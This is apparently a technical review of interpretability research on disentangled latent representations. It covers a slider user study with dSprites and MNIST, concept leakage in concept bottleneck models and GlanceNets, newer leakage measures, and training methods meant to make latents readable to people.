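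The final data included 90 crowdworkers for the synthetic datasets, 15 for each combination of dataset and task. Of these, 30 used the sliders and 60 took tests with still pictures. Each slider user tried all three models in random order, with five puzzles per model. For MNIST there were 105 crowdworkers, 15 per model, with seven puzzles each. Another 13 people, all students, did the tasks while thinking aloud.

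These are the results for five latents, with difficulty rated from 1 to 7:

| Data | Model | DCI | MIG | Puzzles solved | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Curves | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Curves | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
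| Curves | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |
| MNIST | Autoencoder | – | – | 38% | 5.6 |
| MNIST | VAE | – | – | 40% | 5.9 |
| MNIST | InfoGAN | – | – | 51% | 5.7 |
| MNIST | β-TCVAE | – | – | 62% | 5.0 |
| MNIST | β-TCVAE with digit labels | – | – | 73% | 3.4 |

People solved more puzzles as the disentanglement scores rose on both synthetic datasets. On dSprites, they solved nearly four out of five puzzles with the true factors, but fewer than one out of five with the autoencoder. They still failed a quarter of the dSprites puzzles when the latents were perfectly disentangled, with a score of 1.00.

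The two VAEs had the same DCI score, but participants found the one for dSprites much harder. The students' comments suggest why. The VAE for the curves had one latent for slope and another for height, and a student quickly identified both. The VAE for dSprites moved the shape diagonally along a curved path. Another student worked out that two of the sliders controlled position but found the diagonal movement confusing. People can probably learn to read position along diagonal axes, which block-wise alignment allows, but it seems to take some effort.

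### Which differences are reliable

Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests. To allow for chance findings among so many, they lowered the usual significance threshold of 0.05 to 0.00011. The appendix gives these p-values for differences in the share of puzzles solved:

| Comparison | dSprites | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder and true factors | 0.0000006 | 0.00002 |
| Autoencoder and VAE | 0.0009 | 0.002 |
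| VAE and true factors | 0.003 | 0.006 |

Only the difference between the autoencoder and the true factors is statistically significant. On dSprites, Ross and colleagues also found that the true factors were rated significantly less difficult than both the autoencoder and the VAE. For the curves, no difference in difficulty was significant, and the VAE and the true factors had almost identical ratings.

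The threshold is strict, because many of the 435 tests used related measures of the same people's performance. The VAE came between the other two models on both datasets, which is unlikely to be pure chance. But the study is much better evidence that people can tell very entangled latents from perfect ones than that they benefit from partial disentanglement, which is what most methods achieve.

The MNIST results are weaker. The difference in puzzles solved between the autoencoder and the labelled β-TCVAE has a p-value of 0.0006, which is too high to meet the threshold. The models' difference on another measure does meet it. This measure adds up the mismatch between the pictures over the time spent on a puzzle.

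The comparison between the autoencoder and the β-TCVAE trained without labels is the more important test of the expectation that independent latents are readable. The reported averages and spreads imply a p-value between 0.01 and 0.02 for the difference in puzzles solved. On the mismatch measure, the β-TCVAE's average was slightly worse than the autoencoder's (16.0 against 15.7) because a few participants did extremely badly, but its median was better (10.5 against 14.5).

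Participants also saw only one trained network for each method and number of latents. Locatello and colleagues had found that random starts account for much of the variation in disentanglement, so another β-TCVAE might have been easier or harder to use. With 15 people per model and one network, we can't tell whether a difference in results came from the method or the random start.

### Why still pictures failed to separate the models

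In the other tests, participants saw a picture and guessed whether one of its latents was low, medium or high. To help them, some had traversals, shown as five rows of seven pictures, and others had exemplars, with eight pictures for each level. Participants could ask for more examples, and they learned after each guess whether they were right. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Data and display | Autoencoder | VAE | True factors |
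|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, exemplars | 61% | 76% | 75% |
| dSprites, traversals | 56% | 73% | 60% |
| Curves, exemplars | 81% | 67% | 65% |
| Curves, traversals | 71% | 59% | 57% |

None of these differences passes the threshold, and the entangled autoencoder did best for the curves. Participants' confidence in their answers also barely differed between the models.

The students' comments help to explain this. The students mostly matched the test picture to the most similar-looking example, without working out what the latent did. One first formed hypotheses about the latents but found them irrelevant to the answers. For some of the autoencoder's latents, the low-value examples all looked alike, and so did the high-value ones, which made matching very easy.

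Some latents of the true-factor models were hard for the opposite reason. People were almost perfect on questions about shape, size and slope, but their accuracy fell almost to 33% on rotation and phase. "Low" meant values between the 1st and 5th percentiles, and "high" meant values between the 95th and 99th. For rotation, these ranges lie on either side of zero and are only about 22 degrees apart on average. "Medium" was about half a turn, which leaves a square or an ellipse looking unchanged. Someone who understood rotation perfectly but overlooked small tilts could therefore get only about 44% right, by recognising the half-turned hearts and guessing the rest.

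The layout of the traversals mattered too. In dSprites, people did badly on horizontal position, where the shape moved along the row of pictures, and almost perfectly on vertical position. With exemplars, accuracy was in between for both. A published traversal could make one latent look clearer than another just because of how the researchers arranged the pictures.

These results are a good reason to distrust tests based on matching still pictures, but they don't prove that sliders are better for understanding. Ross and colleagues deliberately made the still-picture test differ from the slider test in several ways. The still-picture test showed one latent at a time, put the examples in a separate part of the screen, and gave feedback only after each answer. It also asked people to read a latent's value from a picture, while the slider test asked them to use latents to change a picture, and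 a person could be good at only one of these tasks.

### The names people gave

In the MNIST sessions, ten students each used three models and could type a name beside every control. Half used models with five latents and half used models with ten. With five latents, only 20% of students on average could name a given autoencoder latent. For β-TCVAE, with or without digit labels, at least 80% gave some description of every latent.

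Students agreed most on names where the model had received labels. They called the ten buttons "number", "digit" or "class". For one slider of the same model they wrote "ccw" (counterclockwise), "LR skew", "rotation", "rotate" and "skew rotate cw/ccw", which all describe some kind of tilt. They called another slider "thickness", "wide", "width" and "horiz thickness somewhat". They agreed much less on a third, which they called "up", "widthish", "paint white" and "rotate cw, change focus".

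Without digit labels, β-TCVAE often changed the digit and its style together. Students called one slider "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0". Each name could accurately describe what the student saw, because a slider that mixes thickness with digit identity might thicken one digit and turn another into something else. A student who tried only a few starting pictures would give it a name that didn't fit the others.

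The researchers decided for themselves which labels were consistent and did not calculate an agreement rate, so the names are hard to compare with the 32.1% average agreement on face latents, where participants chose from a fixed list. Some participants also had trouble naming latents they felt they understood. One student could tell what certain latents of β-TCVAE were doing but had no agreed word for it. Another could write down the meanings but worried that they might be wrong. Nobody tested whether a second person could use these names to predict what the sliders did.

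All ten students found the labelled model easier to understand than the autoencoder, and all mentioned that they could choose the digit directly. Eight also found the labelled model's other latents at least partly understandable, but none claimed to understand the model completely. Much of its advantage over the other models may therefore come from the one latent that represents the digit, a very familiar concept that people had supplied through the labels.

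### From five latents to ten

If each latent changes only one thing, a person can set the sliders one at a time, so ten sliders should take about twice as long as five. If the latents interact, the person also has to think about pairs of sliders, and going from five sliders to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45. Extra latents should therefore cause people much more trouble in an entangled model than in a disentangled one.

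The crowdworkers' results on MNIST roughly fit this. When the number of latents rose from five to ten, the median number of puzzles solved, out of seven, fell from three to one with the autoencoder and rose from five to six with the labelled β-TCVAE. The averages changed very little, from 38% to 35% with the autoencoder and from 73% to 71% with the labelled model. The autoencoder's total mismatch tripled, from 15.7 to 47.8, while the labelled model's rose from 6.3 to 7.6. None of these changes passes the strict threshold.

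Students seem to have understood the labelled model less well with ten latents than with five, even when they performed no worse. They rated their understanding of its latents from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.6 among those with five latents and 2.4 among those with ten, though there were only five students in each group. The students with ten latents also reported more frustration.

Students described about four of the labelled model's ten latents as doing little or nothing, giving their sliders labels such as "ignore" and "nothing". β-TCVAE's penalty tends to switch off unneeded latents, so people had roughly six working sliders to understand, plus the digit buttons. The study can't show how well people would understand ten latents that all mattered.

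The study provides little evidence about whether people can interpret hundreds of latents. Ross and colleagues suggest that people may be inherently unable to interpret 100 latents at once because working memory is limited, unless only a few matter at a time. They propose letting people write labels and arrange the sliders into groups. The names in the MNIST task already worked as a kind of external memory, so people may have done better with ten latents than they would have without the names.

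### Exclusions and success without understanding

Ross and colleagues recruited 156 crowdworkers for the MNIST experiment but excluded anyone who solved none of the seven puzzles, which left 105. They kept 88% of participants for the labelled model with ten latents, but only 42% for the autoencoder with ten latents. Excluding these people removed those who found a model hardest, so the averages make the difficult models look easier to understand than they were.

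Counting the excluded participants as having solved nothing lowers the ten-latent autoencoder's score from 35% to about 15% and the labelled model's from 71% to about 62%, which widens the gap between them from 36 to about 48 percentage points. By this count, the exclusions understated the main result. But some people failed with InfoGAN and the labelled model because they never realised they could click the buttons, so a score of zero did not always mean the latents were unreadable.

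A larger difficulty is that people can solve puzzles without knowing what any latent means. They can move one slider until the agreement stops rising, then move to the next. Students did this when they could not make sense of a model, and one found it easy enough to "hold a conversation" at the same time. Whether this works depends on how the agreement percentage changes as the sliders move, as well as on what the latents mean. Eight of the ten students said that the percentage did not match their own sense of similarity.

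Ross and colleagues also considered whether some models were easier to use only because they could produce fewer different pictures, which left fewer wrong ones to search through. The autoencoder reconstructed MNIST digits most accurately and β-TCVAE least accurately, which fits this explanation. But the labelled β-TCVAE reconstructed digits better than the unlabelled one and was still easier to use. For the curves, the true-factor model could reproduce every example exactly and still had the best results.

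Other evidence also suggests that understanding helped. Students who understood the sliders knew which one to choose and which way to move it, and often needed only one pass through the list. Crowdworkers improved most consistently between the early and later puzzles when they used the true factors or the labelled model, and sometimes got worse when they used the autoencoders. On dSprites, the agreement stays at zero until the two shapes overlap, so people can't work out from the percentage alone which way to move a shape that is far from its target.

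Comparing people with a simple program would make the evidence stronger. The program would move one slider at a time to wherever the agreement was highest, without understanding what the sliders do. If it also did much better with the true factors than with the autoencoder, part of the difference between the models would come from how easy the best settings are to find one slider at a time. Researchers could also ask people to predict the picture a slider will produce before they move it, since the agreement percentage can't help them do that.

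### Later studies with people

No one seems to have directly replicated this comparison between entangled and disentangled latents, although a replication may exist, since studies of slider interfaces appear in several fields. More recent work is mostly about interface design. In *Interactive visual exploration of latent spaces for explainable ai*, Metta, Cappuccio and Rinzivillo (2025) present sliders for a β-VAE trained on medical images but leave user interaction and measurements for later work.

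Participants in the *LatentGandr* (2026) user study found it somewhat unclear which visual features each slider controlled. Several said sliders became harder to interpret when they changed more than one feature, and some noticed that different sliders had overlapping effects. Participants suggested adding labels or restricting the images to one kind of animal. These comments support the idea that mixing features makes latents harder to read, but they come from a questionnaire about two interfaces, and the study was not designed to compare different amounts of mixing.

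In *From Embeddings to Exploration*, Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026) had 16 people use both an interactive display based on a VAE and a static map that placed similar examples close together. The interactive display substantially improved their reasoning about what would happen if an input were different, though the static map sometimes showed the boundaries between classes more clearly. The study supports Ross and colleagues' preference for interaction, but it doesn't show whether the latents need to be disentangled. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) measure whether people can predict a feature's response to a new image, but they test sparse features of vision models.

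None of these experiments tests D1 and D2 separately. Experimenters could do this with the slider task on dSprites by keeping the true factors but shuffling the 32 horizontal positions along their slider. MIG would still be 1, because the slider would still determine the position exactly and affect nothing else. If people solved far fewer puzzles than with the ordinary slider, that would be direct evidence that they need the order, which MIG ignores.

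## When a named concept carries hidden information

People can only test a name against the changes they see. Someone who watches a latent rise whenever a sprite grows will reasonably call the latent "size". If the sprite never leaves the middle of the picture, they won't find out that the latent also responds to position. This hidden dependence is called concept leakage, and it can happen even when every training image has a correct label for the concept.

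### Predicting position from shape and size

Marconato, Passerini and Teso tested for leakage with dSprites in *GlanceNets* (2022). One of their networks was a concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts and then classifies images from those predictions alone. It learned shape, size and rotation from full labels, on sprites that stayed close to the centre. The researchers then moved the sprites around and used the same latents to predict whether a sprite was within a fixed distance of one corner, which depends only on position.

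A sprite's shape, size and rotation carry no information about its position, so a classifier given only those should do no better than guessing when predicting position. Marconato and colleagues measured leakage as $2|a-\tfrac12|$, where $a$ is the classifier's accuracy, which gives 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect accuracy. The concept bottleneck model scored 80%, which means 90% accuracy if the two classes are equally common.

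For example, the network could estimate size by counting white pixels in the central part of the picture. That gives the right answer for every training image. But when a sprite moves towards the edge, some of its pixels leave the central part and the estimate falls. A large heart near the edge then gets the same estimate as a small heart in the middle, so the "size" latent also depends on position.

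An explanation built on a latent that encodes more than its name suggests can be false even though it uses familiar words. Marconato and colleagues describe a latent for "red" that also responds to a few blue objects. If the model classifies a blue object as positive because of that latent, the explanation will be that the object is red. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a photograph where a latent called "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model answer "male". A reader of the explanation would think the model had used the person's age.

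### Early experiments with digits

Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021, in an experiment that the GlanceNets paper describes and repeats. They trained two latents to recognise handwritten 4s and 5s, using only images of those digits. The two latents could then sort all the other digits into even and odd significantly better than chance. In the same year, Margeloiu and colleagues found that leakage persisted when the network learned its concepts separately from the final task, and that adding concept labels did not prevent it.

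Marconato and colleagues argue that more labels should make leakage worse, because latents that match the 4s and 5s better also convey more about the other digits. This doesn't seem right if the match is perfect, because the latents for "4" and "5" would then both be zero for each of the other eight digits. Four of those digits are even and four are odd, so the latents wouldn't help tell even from odd. But every training image is either a 4 or a 5. However many of them have labels, the network never learns how to represent a 7, and its response may depend on whatever the 7 has in common with a 4 or a 5.

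### The definition and its bounds

In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues define leakage as the advantage that the best predictor gets from the named latents over the best predictor that ignores them. Let $X$ be the image, $M$ the named latents, $Y$ the label and $G$ the factors outside the names, such as position. The label depends only on $G$. Leakage is then

$$\Lambda=\max_q\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(Y\mid X)\big]-\max_r\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log r(Y)\big]$$

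Here $q$ can use the image only through its named latents, and $r$ can use only the frequency of each answer. If a label is yes or no with equal frequency, the best $r$ scores −1 bit. A predictor that is right 90% of the time must have at least 0.53 bits of information about the label, while one that is right 64% of the time may have as little as 0.06 bits.

The experimenter sets $G$ by intervention, because a correlation could make a latent appear to leak when it doesn't. If big sprites were usually on the right, knowing a sprite's size would help predict its position, even if the latent contained only size.

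Marconato and colleagues prove that leakage lies between two amounts of mutual information:

$$I(M;Y)\le\Lambda\le I(G;Y)$$

The upper bound holds because the latents cannot contain more information about the label than position does. If the encoder always gives the same latents for the same image, leakage equals the lower bound. Leakage can be higher if the encoder adds noise, as a VAE does, because the predictor in the definition averages over all the codes an image might receive, and that average can be more informative than a single code.

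### Why aligned latents cannot leak

Latents aligned with shape and size don't respond to position. Since the experimenter chooses position independently of shape and size, these latents' readings have the same distribution for sprites near the corner as for sprites far from it. The readings therefore don't help predict whether a sprite is near the corner, and $\Lambda$ is zero.

The same argument applies when the extra information belongs to another named concept. Suppose a model has latents for fur, tail and ear shape, and only ear shape distinguishes the cats from the dogs in its data. If the latents are aligned, the ones for fur and tail don't help tell cats from dogs.

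Alignment prevents leakage only for inputs on which the alignment holds. A latent that counts central pixels is aligned with size while sprites stay near the middle, but it leaks information about position once they move away. A latent can also be free of leakage without being aligned. The scrambled size scale carries no information about position, but it is still hard to read.

### What zero leakage on one label can show

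Marconato and colleagues also argue that if leakage is zero, the latents contain no information about $G$. This step is wrong. They rely on the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source, and take it to give $I(M;Y)\ge I(M;G)$. But the label depends on the latents' hidden information only through $G$, so the inequality runs the other way:

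$$I(M;Y)\le I(M;G)$$

The reversed inequality is in the 2023 preprint and remains in the version published in the journal *Entropy*.

A latent called "size" could, for example, equal the sprite's size, plus 0.05 when the sprite is in the upper half of the picture. The sizes in dSprites are 0.1 apart, so a reading of 0.85 means a sprite of size 0.8 in the upper half. The latent carries one bit about vertical position. If the label is whether the sprite is on the left or the right, and the experimenter sets the two coordinates independently, this bit doesn't help predict the label. Leakage is therefore zero even though the latent contains information about position.

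The bounds and the result about aligned latents don't depend on the mistaken step, so they still hold. The error matters for testing, because passing a leakage test with one label is weaker evidence than the paper suggests. A better test would measure how well the predictor recovers the outside factor itself, such as the sprite's exact position. If even the best predictor gains nothing from the latents, they contain no information about position, though they may still contain information about something nobody tested.

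### Continuous codes or mixed factors

Leakage can also occur on inputs just like the training data. Marconato and colleagues discuss a 2022 example from Havasi and colleagues, in which a model has to distinguish cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have fur and tails, so the concepts should be useless for telling them apart. But the network represents each yes-or-no concept with a continuous number. If the fur latent is usually 0.99 for dogs and 0.95 for cats, a classifier can use that difference to separate them, even though it has nothing to do with whether they have fur. Havasi and colleagues attributed leakage to this use of continuous values for discrete concepts, as did Lockhart and colleagues the same year.

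That explanation suggests an easy remedy of rounding each latent to 0 or 1 before the classifier receives it. Both animals then get a 1 for fur, and the difference disappears. Havasi and colleagues proposed such a model, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes it as an improvised way to limit how much information gets through.

Marconato and colleagues reply that leakage actually comes from failing to separate the factors a latent should encode from those it should not. A fur latent that depended only on fur would not differ between cats and dogs, whether or not it was continuous. Their account covers more cases, since it explains why a yes-or-no latent for "large" can leak if it switches off whenever a sprite approaches the edge, and why a continuous latent for size need not leak. Even when rounded, twenty latents can together carry up to 20 bits,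 far more than most labels require.

But a failure to separate factors is nearly the definition of leakage, so it doesn't explain why training produces it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck* takes a more helpful distinction from information theory. A representation is sufficient for a concept if it keeps all the information about that concept, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. Training on concept labels rewards a latent for being sufficient, but usually doesn't penalise it for containing more. When the network also trains on the final task, training rewards extra information that improves its answers. Continuous values leave more room for that information, so the two explanations are compatible. Rounding is therefore a sensible precaution, though it can't guarantee that a latent contains only information about its concept.

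### GlanceNets

GlanceNets are concept-based models designed to produce aligned latents and avoid leakage. They start from a VAE and divide its latents into two groups. The named latents go to a simple linear classifier, which predicts the label. The others only help the decoder reconstruct the image, so they can hold details that have no name.

The prior also differs from an ordinary VAE's. Each class has its own bell-shaped cloud in the latent space, and the centre of the cloud is that class's prototype. Training makes this quantity as large as possible:

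$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)+\log p(y|z_J)+\gamma\,\Omega(z,g)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|y)\big)$$

The first two terms reward good reconstructions and correct classifications. $\Omega$ is higher when the named latents $z_J$ agree with the concept labels $g$, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. Only some of the images need concept labels, which can come from a separate dataset.

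A trained GlanceNet does not classify images that appear too different from its training data. It rejects an image if the image's code is too far from every prototype or if the decoder reconstructs the image too poorly. In a model trained on 4s and 5s, for example, a 3 can fail the distance test and an 8 can fail the reconstruction test. Marconato and colleagues set the thresholds to accept 95% of the training images, so the model will probably also reject about one in 20 new images of the kinds it was trained on.

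They compared GlanceNets with concept bottleneck models on three datasets, with concept labels for between 1% and 100% of the training images. GlanceNets had better alignment, measured by linear DCI, in 13 of 15 comparisons and similar accuracy in 14. The leakage tests gave these results, with rejected images receiving a random label:

| Model | Leakage, digits | Leakage, dSprites |
|---|---|---|
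| Concept bottleneck model | about 28% | 80% |
| GlanceNet without rejection | about 30% | 98% |
| GlanceNet | about 2% | negligible |

Rejection accounts for essentially all of the improvement. Without it, GlanceNets leaked at least as much as the concept bottleneck model, despite their generally better alignment on familiar images. The model with rejection turned away about 85% of the unfamiliar digits. Giving random labels to that many images would alone cut leakage from 30% to about 4.5%, if the accepted images leaked as much as the rejected ones. On dSprites, the model rejected almost every test image.

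Refusing to answer is a good response when a wrong explanation would have serious consequences. But it protects people from leaky latents without reducing the leakage, and it doesn't help someone who needs an answer about the unfamiliar image. Both experiments also used test images very different from the training images, so they provide no evidence about the leakage between cats and dogs, where every image is familiar.

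In 2023, the same researchers acknowledged two further limits. GlanceNets are designed to align with generative factors rather than the user's own concepts, and they need a moderate number of labels.

### Squares on the right-hand side

The GlanceNets trained on dSprites images in which position hardly varied, so their failure when it did vary may not be surprising. Montero and colleagues gave their networks an easier problem. Their training images showed hearts and ellipses everywhere, but squares only on the left.

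The networks learned from pairs of images. Given an instruction such as "shape", a network had to draw a picture with the shape of the second image and the other properties of the first. The resulting latents were very well disentangled, with DCI scores typically above 0.95 in Montero and colleagues' examples.

When the networks had to reconstruct squares on the right, they typically drew the wrong shape in the correct position, such as an ellipse instead of a square. The encoder had failed as well as the decoder, giving the unseen squares codes that overlapped with those of familiar images. The same happened with capsule-shaped objects in colours that the networks had only seen on other shapes. In a third dataset, of objects held by a robot arm, the errors in the codes were smaller.

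A latent that changes from "square" to "ellipse" when a square moves to the right is responding to position. Someone who tested it only on the training images would have good reason to call it "shape", and a high disentanglement score on those images would support that name. But the name would be wrong for squares on the right, a combination nobody had checked. Datasets of real photographs lack many such combinations, so the problem is probably common outside the laboratory.

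Rejecting unfamiliar inputs may not reliably catch these errors. A test based on distance in the latent space could accept an unseen square if its code is close to those of familiar ellipses. A test based on reconstruction is more likely to catch the error, because the decoder produces the wrong shape, but a small square and a small ellipse differ by only a few pixels. Montero and colleagues did not test GlanceNets, so it isn't clear how often either test would work.

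### Newer measures of leakage

The definition of $\Lambda$ requires a label unrelated to the named concepts, but real labels usually depend on them. For example, redness helps predict whether an apple is ripe, so a "red" latent can predict ripeness without leaking. Newer measures therefore compare the learned latents with the true values of the concepts.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) says that a latent $\hat C_i$ has task leakage if it reveals more about the label than the concept $C_i$ does:

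$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$$

If true redness gives 0.4 bits about ripeness and the "red" latent gives 0.6, the extra 0.2 bits must come from something else. This comparison can miss leakage when a latent is inaccurate, because a latent that loses 0.2 bits about redness and gains 0.2 bits about the apple's smell would look clean. Checking latents one at a time can also miss information that appears only when two are combined.

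The LEAK score from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* considers the whole set of latents. It sorts the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first, and measures how much better the learned concepts predict the label than the true ones do:

$$\mathrm{LEAK}=\frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\mathrm{gap}_\ell,0)$$

Here $k$ is the number of concepts, $\mathrm{gap}_\ell$ is the difference in performance at step $\ell$, and $Z$ scales the result. Starting with the weakest concepts makes sense because they should predict almost nothing, so any success suggests leakage. Setting negative gaps to zero keeps them from hiding leakage at other steps.

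Measures based on mutual information are hard to estimate. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested one in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), using artificial data where they could control the leakage. The measure detected the expected trends, but its stability depended on which classifier they used to estimate the information. They left tests on real datasets for later work.

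*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies two published measures to four kinds of concept-based model. The first, concept-task leakage, is the extra information that the latents carry about the label, averaged over concepts. The second, interconcept leakage, is the extra information that the latents in a pair carry about each other, compared with the true concepts.

| Model | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
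|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck model | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck model | 0.002 | 0.000 |

To improve accuracy, concept embedding models represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck*, this tends to amplify leakage, and here these models leaked almost twice as much as the ordinary model on both measures. The figures come from one training run per model, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

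The energy-based model's scores look excellent, but *Measuring What Matters* explains that it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts. Its latents don't have to carry hidden information, because that information can reach the prediction directly from the image. *In Defense of Information Leakage* counts this kind of bypass as a route for leakage.

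## Training representations that people can read

Making latents independent doesn't make them readable, and latents trained on concept labels can still hold information that their names don't cover. Researchers have therefore added other requirements to training. Some of these requirements are based on an assumption about what human concepts are generally like, and need no labels. Others use words, examples or measurements that people supply.

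### Changes that happen in one place

Zhu and colleagues accept that a network trained without labels can't identify exactly which concepts a user has in mind. A computer can describe a colour by its red, green and blue values or by its hue, saturation and brightness, and images alone give no reason to prefer either. But they think human concepts share some features, and that a network can use these to avoid learning latents nobody would find meaningful.

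One proposed feature of readable latents is spatial constriction, which means that a latent always changes the same part of the image. For example, a latent for a person's fringe should change the top of the face but not the background.

To enforce this in a GAN, they limited where each latent can act on the generator's feature maps, the grids of numbers that it gradually turns into a picture. Suppose a grid has six rows. The network learns one gate that opens at row 3, (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1), and another that closes after row 4, (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0). Their product is (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0), so the latent can change only rows 3 and 4. Two more gates select the columns, which gives a rectangle. The real gates take values between 0 and 1, and a latent's mask $\Pi$ is the average of several rectangles. If $\Gamma$ is the original grid and $\hat\Gamma$ is the grid after the latent has changed it everywhere,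 the generator continues with

$$(1-\Pi)\odot\Gamma+\Pi\odot\hat\Gamma$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the grids cell by cell.

Knowing where a latent acts isn't enough to identify a concept. An object's size and brightness affect much the same pixels, so a latent that mixes them can be just as localised as a latent for either one alone. And some familiar concepts, such as the lighting in a room, affect the whole picture.

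### Changes that look simple

The other proposed feature is perceptual simplicity, meaning that a readable latent controls a visually simple change. In training, the generator makes two images whose codes differ in one latent, and a second network guesses both codes from the images. If the two guesses for a latent are wrong by $e$ and $e'$, its loss is

$$e^2+e'^2\ \text{ when the latent changed},\qquad \tfrac12(e+e')^2\ \text{ when it stayed the same}$$

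Suppose one guess is 0.5 too high and the other is 0.5 too low. The loss is 0.5 for the latent that changed, but for any other latent the errors cancel in the sum and the loss is zero. Training therefore puts more weight on recognising the change. Zhu and colleagues argue that this pushes the generator to give each latent an easily recognised effect.

Simplicity can also distinguish between rotations of the latents that are equally independent. In pictures of simple rooms, one latent controlled wall colour and another controlled floor colour. The researchers rotated these two axes and used an image-recognition network to measure the total visual change along the first one. The total reached a low point whenever that axis controlled only one of the colours.

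A simplicity measure that matched human perception might fail on exactly the pairs of properties that people find hard to separate. Suppose each original axis controls one colour, and a step of 1 along either axis changes the picture by 1. The same step along a diagonal changes each colour by 0.71. If visual differences add up, the picture changes by 1.41, so the diagonal looks less simple than the original axes. If they combine like a straight-line distance, the picture changes by 1, so the diagonal looks just as simple. People's judgements of brightness and saturation, which are hard to separate, follow the straight-line pattern.

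The measure doesn't necessarily match human perception. For photographs of faces, it gave a very low value to the latent for saturation, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the network's greater sensitivity to high-level changes.

They also turned the total over all latents into a score for choosing between trained networks without labels. Locatello and colleagues had found no label-free quantity that consistently tracked disentanglement. The new score was tested on 1,800 of their dSprites networks. Among those that used at least five latents, its ranking correlated with DCI at 0.72 and with MIG at 0.66. Including the others lowered the correlations to 0.44 and 0.49, because a network can look simple by not encoding some of the factors. The researchers knew that dSprites has five factors, but someone exploring new data would not know how many there are.

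Training with the two requirements worked well on the room pictures, raising a standard measure of disentanglement from 84 out of 100 for InfoGAN to 92. On dSprites, the simplicity loss alone raised it from 65 to 84. Adding the spatial masks reduced it to 81, a small drop compared with the variation between random starts. Zhu and colleagues say that the spatial assumption does not hold for dSprites, presumably because changing a shape's position affects pixels all over the picture.

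The method also lowered their simplicity score on two collections of face photographs, from 10.9 to 8.1 and from 33.4 to 18.7. This is weaker evidence because the training encourages the same property that the score measures. The researchers named the face latents themselves, with labels such as hair thickness and smile. Their experiments support the idea that these assumptions help networks find known factors, but don't test whether other people could name the latents.

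Some researchers instead assume that people think in concrete examples, or that only a few concepts should be active at once. Part-prototype networks, for instance, compare parts of an image with stored parts of training images. Marconato and colleagues point out that these stored parts can be arbitrary combinations of foreground and background if this helps the network classify accurately.

### Uncorrelated axes

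*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes a module that goes inside a network and gives chosen concepts their own axes. It first whitens the latents, which means transforming them so that each has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. It then rotates them to match the concepts. The rotation does no harm to the whitening, because for any rotation matrix $Q$ and whitened latents $z$,

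$$\mathrm{Cov}(Qz)=Q\,I\,Q^\top=I$$

where $I$ is the covariance matrix of uncorrelated latents with variance 1.

This freedom to rotate the latents is also why independence cannot identify Gaussian factors, but here examples of a concept determine the rotation. Suppose the latents are the 45-degree mixtures of size and brightness, so that objects of size 2 and average brightness have the code (1.41, 1.41). Examples of such objects show that size runs along the diagonal, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives size its own latent.

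Whitening becomes a problem when the concepts are correlated. If height and foot length have a correlation of 0.8, two uncorrelated axes can't match both exactly. When both concepts count equally, each axis in the best pair has a correlation of 0.89 with its intended concept and 0.45 with the other. The "height" axis would then give a reader a fairly good estimate of height, mixed with some information about foot length that height doesn't explain.

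Marconato and colleagues say it is unclear how uncorrelated, equally scaled axes relate to interpretability. The whitening seems useful mainly because it leaves the axes free to be rotated to fit the examples, which connect an axis to a word.

### Words from a demonstration

A person who gives a robot instructions needs it to understand their own words. Hristov, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2018), in *Interpretable Latent Spaces for Learning from Demonstration*, let the user define groups of words, such as red and blue for colour or small and big for size. Each group gets one latent, and a simple linear classifier has to predict the word from that latent alone. The rest of the model is a β-VAE, and training minimises

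$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\log p(x|z)]+\gamma\sum_i H(z_iw_i^\top,y_i)$$

The first two terms are the usual penalty and reconstruction loss. In the last term, $H$ measures how badly the classifier with weights $w_i$ predicts the user's word $y_i$ from latent $z_i$. Images without words still contribute to the first two terms. The model also has spare latents for properties the user hasn't mentioned, such as position.

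The same images can therefore produce different latents for different users. On a version of dSprites with coloured shapes, one set of words produced latents for colour and size, while another produced latents for shape and size. In a test with real objects, a person sorted juggling balls and orbs by type and colour while describing each step. An eye tracker recorded where the person looked, so the system could match the words to the right part of the camera image.

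Hristov and colleagues measured how well the latents predicted the words, using F1 scores, for which 1 is perfect. On dSprites, the full model scored 0.88 for blue and 0.98 for red. A classifier trained only on labelled images scored 0.76 and 0.78, but it did better than the full model on shapes, with 0.97 against 0.70 for hearts. Both models scored far higher than an ordinary β-VAE, but that comparison is unfair because the researchers decided in advance which latent should predict each group of words, and nothing in the β-VAE's training, which used no words, encouraged it to match those choices.

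The full model's clearest advantage was in recognising when none of the user's words fitted an object. For colours on dSprites, it scored 0.87 on such objects, compared with 0.29 for the classifier. Training tends to place them near zero, between the named groups, and the system treats objects in that region as unknown.

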